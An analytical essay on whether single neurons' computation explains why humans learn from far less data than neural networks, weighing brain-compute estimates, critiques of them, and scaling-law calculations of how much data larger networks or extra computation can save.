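# Whether the computation and energy use of biological neurons explain how efficiently humans learn

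## The claim, and the gap in learning it is meant to explain

People learn many skills from far less experience than artificial neural networks need. Sample efficiency refers to how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. By the age of twelve, a child has heard perhaps a hundred million words and talks fluently, while developers train a leading language model on tens of trillions of words and word-pieces. Possible explanations for the difference include the brain's size, its methods of learning, and what evolution built into it. Another possibility is that each nerve cell computes more than the simple unit that takes its place in an artificial network.

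Ilya Sutskever raised the idea about nerve cells on 25 November 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever helped create AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped set off the deep learning boom, and later co-founded OpenAI and then Safe Superintelligence. Patel asked how people learn so well, and how training would have to change for machines to do the same. Sutskever answered (at 00:31:27 in the transcript) that machines probably could, since people show that such learning is possible. But he named a possible "blocker", which was that "the human neurons do more compute than we think". If this is true and the extra computation plays "an important role", he said, "things might be more difficult".

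His remark about neurons was brief and hedged, and his view of human learning did not rest on it. A few minutes earlier he had argued that evolution might account for how well people see and move, because their ancestors needed those skills for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and coding are too recent for evolution to account for them, yet people learn them well, which suggested to him that people "might have just better machine learning, period". Straight after the remark about neurons, he said that whatever the truth about them, the human example points to some machine learning principle, which he declined to describe. He was therefore offering neurons as a reason why human-like learning might stay hard to build even for someone who knows the principle. The claim that neurons explain human sample efficiency is stronger than the one he made and needs more evidence.

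The remark also relaxes an assumption behind his early work. In the *Ilya Sutskever* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, recorded years before, he recalled why he had expected large networks to succeed. Neurons are slow and fire only about ten times in 100 milliseconds, yet a person can recognise an object in that time, so a network of about ten layers should be able to do it too. This inference holds only if a neuron does roughly as much computation per firing as an artificial unit does. Large networks did succeed at object recognition, but this is weak evidence against neurons doing much more computation than artificial units. AlexNet also had more than a million labelled photographs to learn from, and the plentiful data may have made up for poorer units.

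### Neurons and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out its own. The signals arrive at synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, and the strength of each synapse can change. Most synapses sit on the neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive and combine inputs. When the combined input pushes the cell's voltage high enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along its output fibre to its synapses on other cells. A neuron's input-output function is the rule that maps the signals it receives to the spikes it sends.

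The artificial unit keeps a thin version of this. It descends from the perceptron of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, a brain-inspired algorithm of the late 1950s that, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts, adjusted the strength of the connections between its units with experience. A unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies one simple nonlinear function:

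y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The weights and the constant b are parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and people often compare a parameter to a synapse. The formula leaves out where on a branch an input arrives and any state the cell retains from a moment earlier. Neuroscientists use a similar simplification called the point neuron, which treats all inputs as arriving at one place. The basic artificial unit is simpler still because it also omits timing.

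The human brain has, by the usual estimate, about 86 billion neurons. Estimates of its synapse count range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, or about 1,200 to 12,000 per neuron. The brain uses about 20 watts.

We can compare this with a computer by counting FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. An H100, a common datacentre chip for AI, performs on the order of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision that AI work uses. An artificial unit with 5,000 inputs needs about 10,000 FLOP to produce one output, a multiplication and an addition for each input. Someone who pictures each neuron as an artificial unit therefore already assumes it does thousands of operations per update, one or two per synapse, so Sutskever's phrase "more compute than we think" has to mean more than that. Much of the disagreement between estimates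 of the whole brain's FLOP/s comes from how much more computation people attribute to each neuron.

### Two comparisons

The figure of a hundred million words comes from a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by a critic of the AI researcher Steven Byrnes. The figure is generous, since counts of adult speech around very young children come to a few million words a year, which would make tens of millions by age twelve. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, rounds up to 100 million by thirteen. The essay lists open models trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are 150,000 to 400,000 times the human figure. The essay calls this gap roughly four orders of magnitude, but by its own numbers it is more than five.

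The Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, reaches a similar estimate by assuming that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. That comes to about 200 million tokens by adulthood, compared with tens to hundreds of trillions for a frontier model.

Neither ratio strictly measures sample efficiency, because the definition requires equal performance and these comparisons don't hold performance equal. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and discuss contract law, which a twelve-year-old can't do. A fair comparison would use the amount of text a network needs to match a child's command of one language, which must be well below 15 trillion tokens. The child also gets a great deal of information that isn't words, and how to count it is disputed.

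Sutskever said that a teenager learning to drive is "good to go" after 10 hours, but Byrnes's critic says a few dozen, and the writer at Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles. By the middle of 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion with its supervised driving software switched on. Those totals are about 130,000 and 7 million times the learner's mileage. They are only a loose guide to the amount of training data, because a company need not train on every mile its fleet drives, and Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

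A more serious objection is that the teenager did not start from nothing. Byrnes's critic says people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". Sutskever partly agrees, since he thinks that at five he could already recognize cars well enough for driving. Byrnes also grants the point, but proposes a fairer test, in which any existing general learning algorithm gets the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with unlimited videos and books, and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He argues that no known algorithm would become a human-level driver this way, because if one did, the companies would have used this method, which is much easier than what they did.

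In reply, his critic concedes a good deal, giving 60% odds that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. EfficientZero V2 is a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its surroundings, and the enlarged network would be far too big for the computer in a present-day Tesla. Two years is still much more than 50 hours. So the ratios in the millions are not very informative, but a fair comparison still leaves a gap, and he and his critic mainly disagree about what it would take to close it.

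### Learning in parameters and learning in context

Both comparisons concern training, the kind of learning that changes a network's parameters. A trained model can also learn in context, adapting to new information in its input without changing its parameters. After one example of an invented notation, it will often use the notation correctly. It can also write working code for an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once. The new information changes the pattern of activity inside the network, and the adaptation ends with the session unless someone saves a record.

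Models learn much more efficiently within a session than during training. In June 2026 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* put their sample efficiency during training at a millionth of a human's, which is better read as a figure of speech than as a measurement, and said that their efficiency within a session was clearly improving. The greater efficiency within a session requires more memory. An earlier post, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend*, calculates the difference for Llama 3 70B. The model holds 320 kilobytes of working data for each token in its context, while its parameters, divided by the number of tokens in its training, come to 0.075 bits per token. It therefore stores 35 million times as much about each token in its context as about each token in its training.

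Human learning can be as quick as in-context learning, but it also leaves lasting changes, as training does. People and machines differ most in learning that has to be both quick and lasting, and a theory about neurons would most need to explain that kind.

By late 2026, in-context learning had improved a lot and training rather less. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some of the evidence on training. Patel and Han paired typical model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, and trained the combinations at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about three hours' work for an H100 at full speed. Over that period, better data made training 12.0 times as compute-efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The runs were small and measured savings in computation rather than in examples, but the results fit the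 suspicion that developers have improved the data more than the way networks learn from it. As of June, models in everyday use also did not update their parameters from the work they did.

The comparison with humans is different when models learn in context. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose and interpret experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test only proposes experiments and reads the results, while a second, fixed AI system writes the code and runs it, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100. The model can carry lessons from one experiment to the next only through its context and notes. Its results on each problem were compared with the best attempt by a human expert working under the same conditions, from a pool of 24 recruits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing time to reach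 the same scores, a ratio of 2.3 with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result is striking, but it measures hours on a chip rather than the number of examples a learner needs, and it leaves out the computation the model spends on its own thinking. The tasks also had quick feedback and were easy to check.

A smaller experiment comes closer to ordinary experience. According to UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*, researchers at MIT put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated desert island for 30 hours with no goal. Six found that a block flies farther if they let go of it in mid-jump. The agents generally did better on later tasks than identical models that had never been on the island, so the gain presumably came from what they carried over from their stay, not from new parameters.

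A year after the interview, Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, bases this forecast in large part on the speed of progress in mathematics, including an AI solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Eleven days later, Patel replied to critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and still counted people's speed at mastering an unfamiliar video game as one of the key differences between them and current AI. These views are consistent because a system can become very capable even if it learns inefficiently. Human sample efficiency is therefore now a poor argument that machines will fall short of people, but it remains a puzzle about learning.

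### What the claim requires

For neurons to explain the puzzle, and for that to make human-like learning hard to reproduce, three things have to be true:

1. Biological neurons compute more than artificial units do.
2. The extra computation serves learning.
3. No cheaper substitute for it exists.

Sutskever's two conditions roughly match the first two items. He left the third unspoken, but his worry about difficulty depends on it.

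Whether a biological neuron computes more than an artificial one depends on the input-output function of single cells. Experimenters can study this by measuring how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron. Needing a large network would not show by itself that the neuron does more useful computation, because its behavior can be hard to imitate in ways that don't affect its role in the brain.

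The extra computation in biological neurons might let the brain react faster or save space and energy without helping it learn. If it does help with learning, it could do so in two ways. First, if each neuron does the work of a hundred artificial units, the brain is equivalent to a much bigger network, and bigger networks tend to need less data. Second, the neuron's machinery could take part in plasticity, the lasting changes in synapses or in the cell itself that result from activity. For example, it might help with credit assignment, which is working out which synapses were responsible for a good or bad result. Engineers could match the first benefit by adding ordinary units to an artificial network, but matching the second might require a new learning rule, the procedure that decides how each synapse or parameter changes after an experience.

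Even if neurons do compute more and people learn better because of it, engineers might get the same benefit more cheaply from simpler parts. Whether they can is more a question of engineering than of biology. If they can, the facts about neurons would still be good neuroscience but would have little bearing on how hard it is to build a machine that learns as efficiently as people do.

People who argue about this often ask whether the neuron's computation is "necessary", which can mean at least three things. It may mean that the computation is one of the reasons humans learn so efficiently, that humans could not learn efficiently without it, or that no learner of any kind could.

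Sight contributes to human learning but isn't necessary for it. A sighted child learns a great deal by looking, yet Byrnes points out that people blind from birth are about as smart and competent as anyone else, except at tasks that require vision.

Evidence that neurons' extra computation takes part in learning would be enough to show that it is a contributing cause. Showing that humans need it would require removing or weakening it in a living brain, leaving the rest alone, and finding that learning became much slower. No experiment on brains could show that every efficient learner needs it, but a single machine built from simple units could refute that claim by learning as efficiently as a person from a comparable starting point. Such a machine would leave open how people do it. It would also leave Sutskever's practical worry, which was about difficulty, unresolved if running it took as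 many resources as imitating the neurons themselves.

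## The view that neurons do extra computation that matters for learning

The case for this view comes in pieces, mostly from people who were arguing about something else.

### New skills

In his interview with Patel, Sutskever ruled out evolution as the explanation for why people learn mathematics and coding well. He concluded that what makes people good at learning is "probably not so much a complicated prior" as something more fundamental. (A prior is a built-in expectation about the world that reduces the data a learner needs.) His argument depends on Patel's distinction between performing well and learning well. Models already beat the average person at mathematics and coding, but that doesn't show they are better at learning.

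The argument is reasonable, although mathematics may borrow from much older abilities with quantity and space, but it rules out only the knowledge that evolution built in for particular skills. A better learning rule, a bigger network, or neurons that compute more per spike would each help with algebra and everything else, so how quickly a student learns programming doesn't favour any of these over the others. Sutskever's phrase "better machine learning" fits a learning rule most naturally, and he mentioned neurons only as a possible further obstacle.

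Comparison with other animals makes neurons seem less likely to be what sets human learning apart. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that human brains increasingly look like scaled-up primate brains, with no major novelty. A monkey's neurons presumably do much the same extra computation as ours, but monkeys don't learn algebra. A defender of the view can answer that all brains have neurons that do this extra computation, that machines lack them, and that humans have more of them than other primates. That answer is consistent, but it makes the neuron only part of the explanation.

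### Dettmers's estimate

In a 2015 blog post, *The Brain vs Deep Learning*, the deep learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's computation at 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, equal to about a million H100s at full speed. He attributed much of this to dendritic spikes, electrical pulses that start in one branch of a neuron and can amplify signals in neighbouring branches. He argued that these spikes make a single neuron resemble a whole convolutional network, the kind that recognises images by sliding small filters across them. Later researchers tested this idea more directly by training deep networks to imitate one cortical neuron.

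His headline figure is a product:

8.6×10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075×10²¹

The first number is the count of neurons, and the second is how many times a second each one updates. The first bracket gives each neuron 10,000 synapses and follows each synapse over five time steps. The second gives it 50 dendrites with five branches each, also over five time steps. Multiplying the two brackets gives 62.5 million operations per neuron per update. An artificial unit with 10,000 inputs needs about 20,000 operations, so by this estimate one neuron does as much computation per update as roughly 3,000 such units.

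Some of these figures are questionable. Dettmers himself says that about 50 billion of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, with four dendrites and around 15 inputs each, though leaving them out would cut the total by only a little more than half. He got the five time steps by converting the time people need to recognise an object, 80 to 200 milliseconds, into video frames at 30 a second. But at 200 updates a second, five steps cover only 25 milliseconds.

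The bigger problem is that the formula multiplies the number of synapses by the number of branches. Byrnes (2021) objects in *Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* that this counts an operation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, even when the synapse is on a different branch. A distant branch needs at most a summary of what happened elsewhere, so Byrnes would add the two numbers instead. On Dettmers's figures, that gives 10,250 operations rather than 2.5 million, or about 240 times fewer.

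Byrnes treated time in a similar way. The formula combines each of five moments at the synapse with each of five at the branch, for 25 combinations, but a simulation can keep a running record of the neuron's state and update it once per step. At any moment, most synapses have also been silent for hundreds of milliseconds, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. He estimated the combined reduction at a factor of about 50,000.

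Dividing 10²¹ by 50,000 leaves about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about twenty H100s. Byrnes asked readers not to treat that as his estimate, since he was only attacking the reasoning behind 10²¹ and had never simulated a neuron himself. In December 2025 he wrote that he was "more confident in it than ever", referring to his objection. The objection looks right. Multiplying would make sense only if each synapse interacted separately with each distant branch, and Dettmers describes no process that does this. He describes amplification that passes from branch to branch, which a sum can include.

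Dettmers thought the true figure was even higher, and called his estimate a lower bound, because it omits, among other things, the signals that travel back from the cell body into the dendrites, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the proteins and genes whose activity changes as a neuron works. It also omits learning, because he thought nobody understood the brain's learning well enough to estimate how much computation it takes. He counted only the operations that turn inputs into outputs. For sample efficiency, omitting learning matters more than the faulty multiplication. Even if 10²¹ had been correct, it would have shown only that neurons do a lot of computation, without linking that computation to how little data people need. He came closest to making that link when he remarked that a single neuron is complex enough to leave little need for learning rules that span many neurons.

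He also called it "rather arrogant" to hope that better algorithms will get by with less computation than the brain. He argued that brains use so much energy that evolution must have optimised them heavily, so whatever complexity remains is probably there for a reason. This argument has some force, but evolution could select only among things that cells can do, and the most efficient method for a cell may be wasteful on a chip. Byrnes gives an example in the discussion under his 2023 post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. If the brain represents each thing by a sparse random set of active neurons, a programmer could give each thing a serial number instead.

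Dettmers did not soften his position. In a comment written no later than 2021, he held that intelligence is "all about compute capabilities" and that human-level AI is physically impossible on classical computers. In December 2025 he wrote again about the physical reality of computation in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. His forecasts are about how capable machines can become. AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 is strong evidence against those forecasts, but much weaker evidence about how much data machines need.

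### The argument from the cell

Besides adding up voltages, a neuron carries out the many molecular processes of a living cell. In *Natural Intelligence*, Lloyd and Reilly (2025) try to count all of this activity in "bio-ops", elementary molecular changes with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. Copying DNA involves bio-ops, and so does the binding of a transmitter molecule at a synapse. A human body runs on about 100 watts. Lloyd and Reilly suppose that 1 to 10% of this goes directly into bio-ops, at 0.1 to 1 electron volt each (a unit of energy suited to single molecules). They estimate that one person performs 10²⁰ to 10²² bio-ops a second, the same range they estimate for all the world's computers and phones. They write that one person has more processing power in these units than "all the data centers in the world".

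Their answer doesn't quite follow from their inputs. At those energies, 1 to 10 watts could power between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²⁰ reactions a second, and even the full 100 watts, used entirely on the reactions that need the least energy, would power fewer than 10²².

The comparison is also lopsided, because Lloyd and Reilly count individual bonds in the body but logical operations in the machines, at 10 to 100 billion a second per processor. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and runs at more than a billion cycles a second. If one in a hundred of its transistors switches on each cycle, the chip performs nearly 10¹⁸ switches a second. By this count, roughly a hundred to ten thousand H100s would match their figure for a person, and large datacentres hold more than that.

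Most of these reactions have nothing to do with thinking, which is a more serious problem for a theory of learning. Lloyd and Reilly themselves attribute at most a few percent of a person's bio-ops to the firing of neurons and synapses. By the same measure, a cow computes more than a person because it has a larger metabolism.

A chemical reaction in a neuron contributes to thought only if it depends on the signals the cell receives and then affects the signals it sends, now or later. Much of a cell's upkeep doesn't meet this condition. For example, a neuron constantly makes ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, and would die without it. But ATP molecules are interchangeable, whatever the person is thinking about, and the neuron would send the same spikes if its supply came from somewhere else. Similarly, a computer's FLOP count doesn't include its power supply, even though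 the computer can't run without it.

Even for the brain alone, the total depends mainly on what counts as one operation. Lloyd and Reilly assume 10¹¹ neurons that fire ten times a second, each with a thousand synapses that release 10,000 transmitter molecules per spike. They count every molecule and get 10¹⁹ bio-ops a second. But the molecules that cross a synapse together mostly carry one message, and counting each synapse once per spike gives 10¹⁵ for the same activity. Counting only the information in the spikes gives a few times 10¹².

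Lloyd and Reilly don't claim that metabolism explains human learning, but Worden (2025), in *Multi-State Neurons*, comes closer to such a claim. Worden finds it hard to believe that evolution would use the cell's chemical machinery only for growth and maintenance when brains had so much computing to do. He proposes that signals at some synapses send chemical messengers to the cell body, where reactions produce other messengers that travel out and switch off selected synapses. With N kinds of messenger, a neuron could have up to 2ᴺ states, and each state would produce a different working circuit from the same wiring. Worden suggests that artificial networks could use such neurons to learn faster and in a more focused way.

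This proposal passes the test that ATP fails, because the messengers would depend on the neuron's inputs and change its outputs. Worden gives dendrites a length of about 500 micrometres and the messengers a top speed of 10 micrometres a second, so a trip to the far end takes at least 50 seconds. That is too slow for catching a ball but might be fine for learning. He says he has no new experimental evidence, and nobody had yet tried the idea in a computational model. His main argument, that it would be surprising if evolution had left such machinery unused, is weak evidence about what neurons do. Experiments on whether cells store memories internally bear on the question more directly.

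### The smallness objection

Gwern argues that if this machinery made each synapse worth thousands of parameters, the brain should outclass language models by far more than it seems to. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has roughly 0.1 trillion parameters, and the brain, on a very loose estimate, has the equivalent of 100 trillion. That makes GPT-3 a thousandth the size of a brain if each synapse counts as one parameter, and a millionth if each counts as a thousand. Yet it doesn't feel to Gwern as though GPT-3 knows or does less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does. If it did, a human head would have to contain more than 99,999 other things that each needed a whole GPT-3, and Gwern asks what they could be.

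Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had a similar reaction to GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported his view that the model contains "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any single person, though it has at most a trillion connections and the brain has 100 trillion. Those figures imply at least ten thousand times more knowledge per connection. Hinton wondered whether the model had a better learning algorithm than people do, and he told a panel at CBMM, a research centre at MIT, that digital networks "can pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights". Nobody has a good way to measure knowledge, so these ratios are impressions, but the objection would hold even if they were too high by a factor of a thousand.

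The best reply is that how much a learner knows is different from how quickly it learns. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, thousands of times more text than a twelve-year-old has heard. Someone who has met so few words will know comparatively little, whatever their brain's capacity. Sutskever made much the same point to Patel, saying that a human being "lacks a huge amount of knowledge" and relies on continual learning instead. He pictures a future superintelligence as rather like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who doesn't know very much yet. Hinton's comparison can even favour people, because if GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than a person after reading thousands of times as much, the person learned more per word.

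Gwern suggests that the extra capacity helps a learner find general rules. He points to "grokking", in which a small network trained on an arithmetic problem first memorises its examples and fails on new ones, then sometimes, much later, begins to get the new ones right. Gwern suspects that an enormous network, trained in large steps on a small and varied set of data, would move from memorised solutions to general ones, and would forget most of what it had seen along the way, as a person does. He rates the proposal "unlikely". Even if he is right, 100 trillion simple synapses could provide the extra capacity without each being worth thousands of parameters.

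A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* offers a different reply, that the amount of information a circuit stores is a poor guide to its size. Circuits that run fast on little energy are usually much larger than the information they hold, so a brain can need a huge network to store modest knowledge. The commenter adds that the brain probably gives up some computational efficiency to learn from less data. But the accompanying figures don't show this trade-off. In those figures, training takes about 10²² operations for the language areas of a human brain and 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so the brain uses less computation as well as less data.

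Byrnes mostly rejects the argument that the brain learns better from little data because its network is very large, though he calls the argument coherent. He suspects that a synapse holds far less information than people assume, and that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000. If a thousand different calculations need the same piece of information, the brain may have to devote a thousand synapses to it.

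A defender of the neuron view can also deny that richer neurons must have more parameters. A dendrite that responds only when several neighbouring inputs arrive together does extra computation, but it may have no extra settings for experience to adjust. It would then add to the neuron's FLOP without adding to what the neuron can store, so the smallness objection would not apply. But to help with learning, the dendrite would have to compute something useful from the start, and an engineer who knew what it computed could build the same function into an artificial unit.

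## The view that brain size and computation per example explain the efficiency

A brain built from simple units could learn from little data if it had enough of them and did enough computation on each experience. Samuel Knoche, the critic of Byrnes discussed earlier, argues for this in the 2026 LessWrong post *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*. He thinks unfair comparisons account for much of the gap. He attributes the rest partly to the brain's size and partly to training methods that get more out of each example. Most of these methods use more computation, and he expects that whatever is still missing from machine learning will too.

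### Many parameters and few examples

Knoche argues that evolution should favour huge networks that learn from small amounts of data. An animal has only one lifetime in which to gather experience, but brains can grow larger over generations as long as the animals can feed them. An AI developer has to divide a limited computation budget between a larger network and more training text, and would waste computation by training a huge network on little data. Knoche compares the brain's roughly 150 trillion synapses with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models. If a synapse is equivalent to one parameter, which is uncertain, the brain is 15 times larger.

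The difference in size is much bigger in cars. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has nearly 5,000 times as many synapses. Tesla can use a whole datacentre for training, but the network that steers has to fit in the car. Knoche suspects this is a main reason self-driving software needs so many miles. He may be right, but his argument assumes driving follows the same kind of scaling law as text.

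The view can hold even if the brain uses less computation in total than a datacentre, and Gwern thinks it increasingly plausible that people do learn with less. By the rough figures quoted earlier, the brain's language areas use about a thirtieth of the computation that went into training GPT-3, but on thousands of times fewer words. That works out to 10¹⁴ operations per word for the child, about a hundred times the 10¹² per token for GPT-3.

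Developers have had little reason to imitate the brain by using more computation on each example. Knoche notes that going through a dataset four times improves a model almost as much as having four times as much text, but that training on new text usually makes more economic sense. Some of the inefficiency of AI training may therefore be due to prices rather than the limits of the method.

### How much data a larger network can save

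In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the formula that people usually use for this trade. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted one equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the trained model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A loss of 3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 5%. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these two terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The equation is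 called the Chinchilla formula, after a model that Hoffmann's team built to test their results.

The published constants were off, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, dropped five outliers, and fitted the equation again:

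L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

This equation gives a limit on what size alone can do. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, and a model is compute-optimal if no other division of the same computation between N and D gives a lower loss. Suppose a developer with such a model makes the network 1% larger and cuts the data by 1%. The computation stays the same, the second term falls by about α percent, and the third rises by about β percent. At the optimum these two changes cancel out:

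α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

With the corrected exponents, the size term is 0.3658/0.3478, or 1.05, times the data term, so the two together are 2.05 times the data term. Now let N grow without limit. The size term disappears, and the data term can rise to 2.05 times its old value before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term varies as 1/D^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 2.05^2.73 ≈ 7.1

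A, B and E have dropped out, so the limit is the same for every compute-optimal model. Most of the saving comes from the first enlargements, and the computation soon becomes very expensive:

| Parameters multiplied by | Data divided by | Computation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 160 |
| no limit | 7.1 | no limit |

A network 15 times larger, which is the advantage Knoche gives the brain over Claude Mythos, would need only 3.9 times less data.

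Patel used this argument against the size explanation in his June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He put the limit at about ten, though the original constants give 8.5. He thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than current models, so he concluded that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The calculation supports him, but his claim that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result is too strong. If both exponents were 0.2, the limit would be 32, and if both were 0.1, it would be about a thousand. The measured exponents are well above those values. If either exponent changes by two of the standard errors that Besiroglu and colleagues report, the limit stays between 6 and 9.

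The choice of starting model matters more. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times the compute-optimal amount. By the corrected formula, a network of unlimited size could reach the same loss with about 1/165 of the text. Part of the ratio between such a model's training text and a child's therefore comes from the developer's decision to save money by using a smaller model. But the unlimited network would still need about 90 billion tokens, roughly 900 times the number of words a child hears by age twelve.

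### Where the formula may fail

The sevenfold limit applies to one way of training, a single pass through fresh text. The smallest dataset used to fit the formula had 5 billion tokens, fifty times a child's hundred million words, and no model had a ratio of parameters to tokens close to the brain's million synapses per word. The runs with the most parameters per token did worse than the formula predicts. The five outliers that Besiroglu and colleagues dropped had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar computing budgets.

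When data is scarce, a bigger network can do worse or better than a smaller one, depending on how it is trained. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes on 100 million tokens. After a single pass through the text, a network with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss (5.30) than one with 72 million (4.87). They then trained with 16 or 32 passes and strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so discourages the network from memorising its examples. With this training, the larger network did better, with a loss of 3.34 compared with 3.62 for the smaller one.

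Xu and colleagues also found that the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape for repeated data. It adds the size term and the data term separately, so the benefit of going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should be the same for every network. In their experiments, the benefit grew with the size of the network. They proposed a formula in which each shortage makes the other matter less:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

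Here U is the number of distinct tokens, and ρ controls how sharply the scarcer resource limits the result. With both formulas fitted to smaller datasets, the new one predicted the losses at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for Chinchilla's.

Size seems to explain less of the efficiency under a better formula. Repeating the calculation above with the new exponents gives a limit of about 2.5, if networks of every size make the same number of passes. That assumption is rough, since small networks did best with more passes. Still, the gain from strong weight decay came from changing the training recipe, and a formula fitted to one recipe can't predict the results of another.

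The Chinchilla formula's predictions also become uncertain far beyond the training runs used to fit it. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of runs and looked for every version of the formula that fitted them as well as the standard procedure's answer did. They then extrapolated these versions to 300 times the computation of the largest run. The highest and lowest predictions of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation by the standard procedure, but in an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75. A brain is much further from the measured runs than these extrapolations, so the figure of seven is only a guide to ordinary training.

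### Using computation in place of data

Researchers have begun to measure directly how well computation can substitute for data, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of text and unlimited computation. Their baseline followed the common practice of making repeated passes over the data and using larger networks, but it soon stopped improving. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the best loss was about 3.75.

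Raising weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual value fixed this. The loss then fell steadily with network size, towards an estimated 3.43 for an infinitely large network. The baseline would need 2.29 times as much data to match that. Training several networks separately and averaging their predictions, a method called ensembling, lowered the loss further. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single network of any size. A plausible reason is that each network learns different features of the same text. With both the size and the number of networks going to infinity, the estimated loss was 3.17, which the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data to match.

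People quote that last figure, but nobody has trained the model it describes. Kim and colleagues got it by fitting curves to a few points, then fitting more curves to the limits of the first ones, a kind of procedure that Mlodozeniec and Frei warn about. The best ensemble they actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75, and the best single network reduced it by a factor of 2.09. They also trained a 300-million-parameter network on text written by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. So a learner may need a lot of computation to learn from little data without needing a large network afterwards.

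They reported a larger saving in data, 17.5-fold, when they gave an extensively trained model further training in mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher on mathematics tests than a model trained on 73 billion. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the ensemble, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used its original settings, whereas smaller batches and repeated passes had already improved a single model trained on the smaller dataset.

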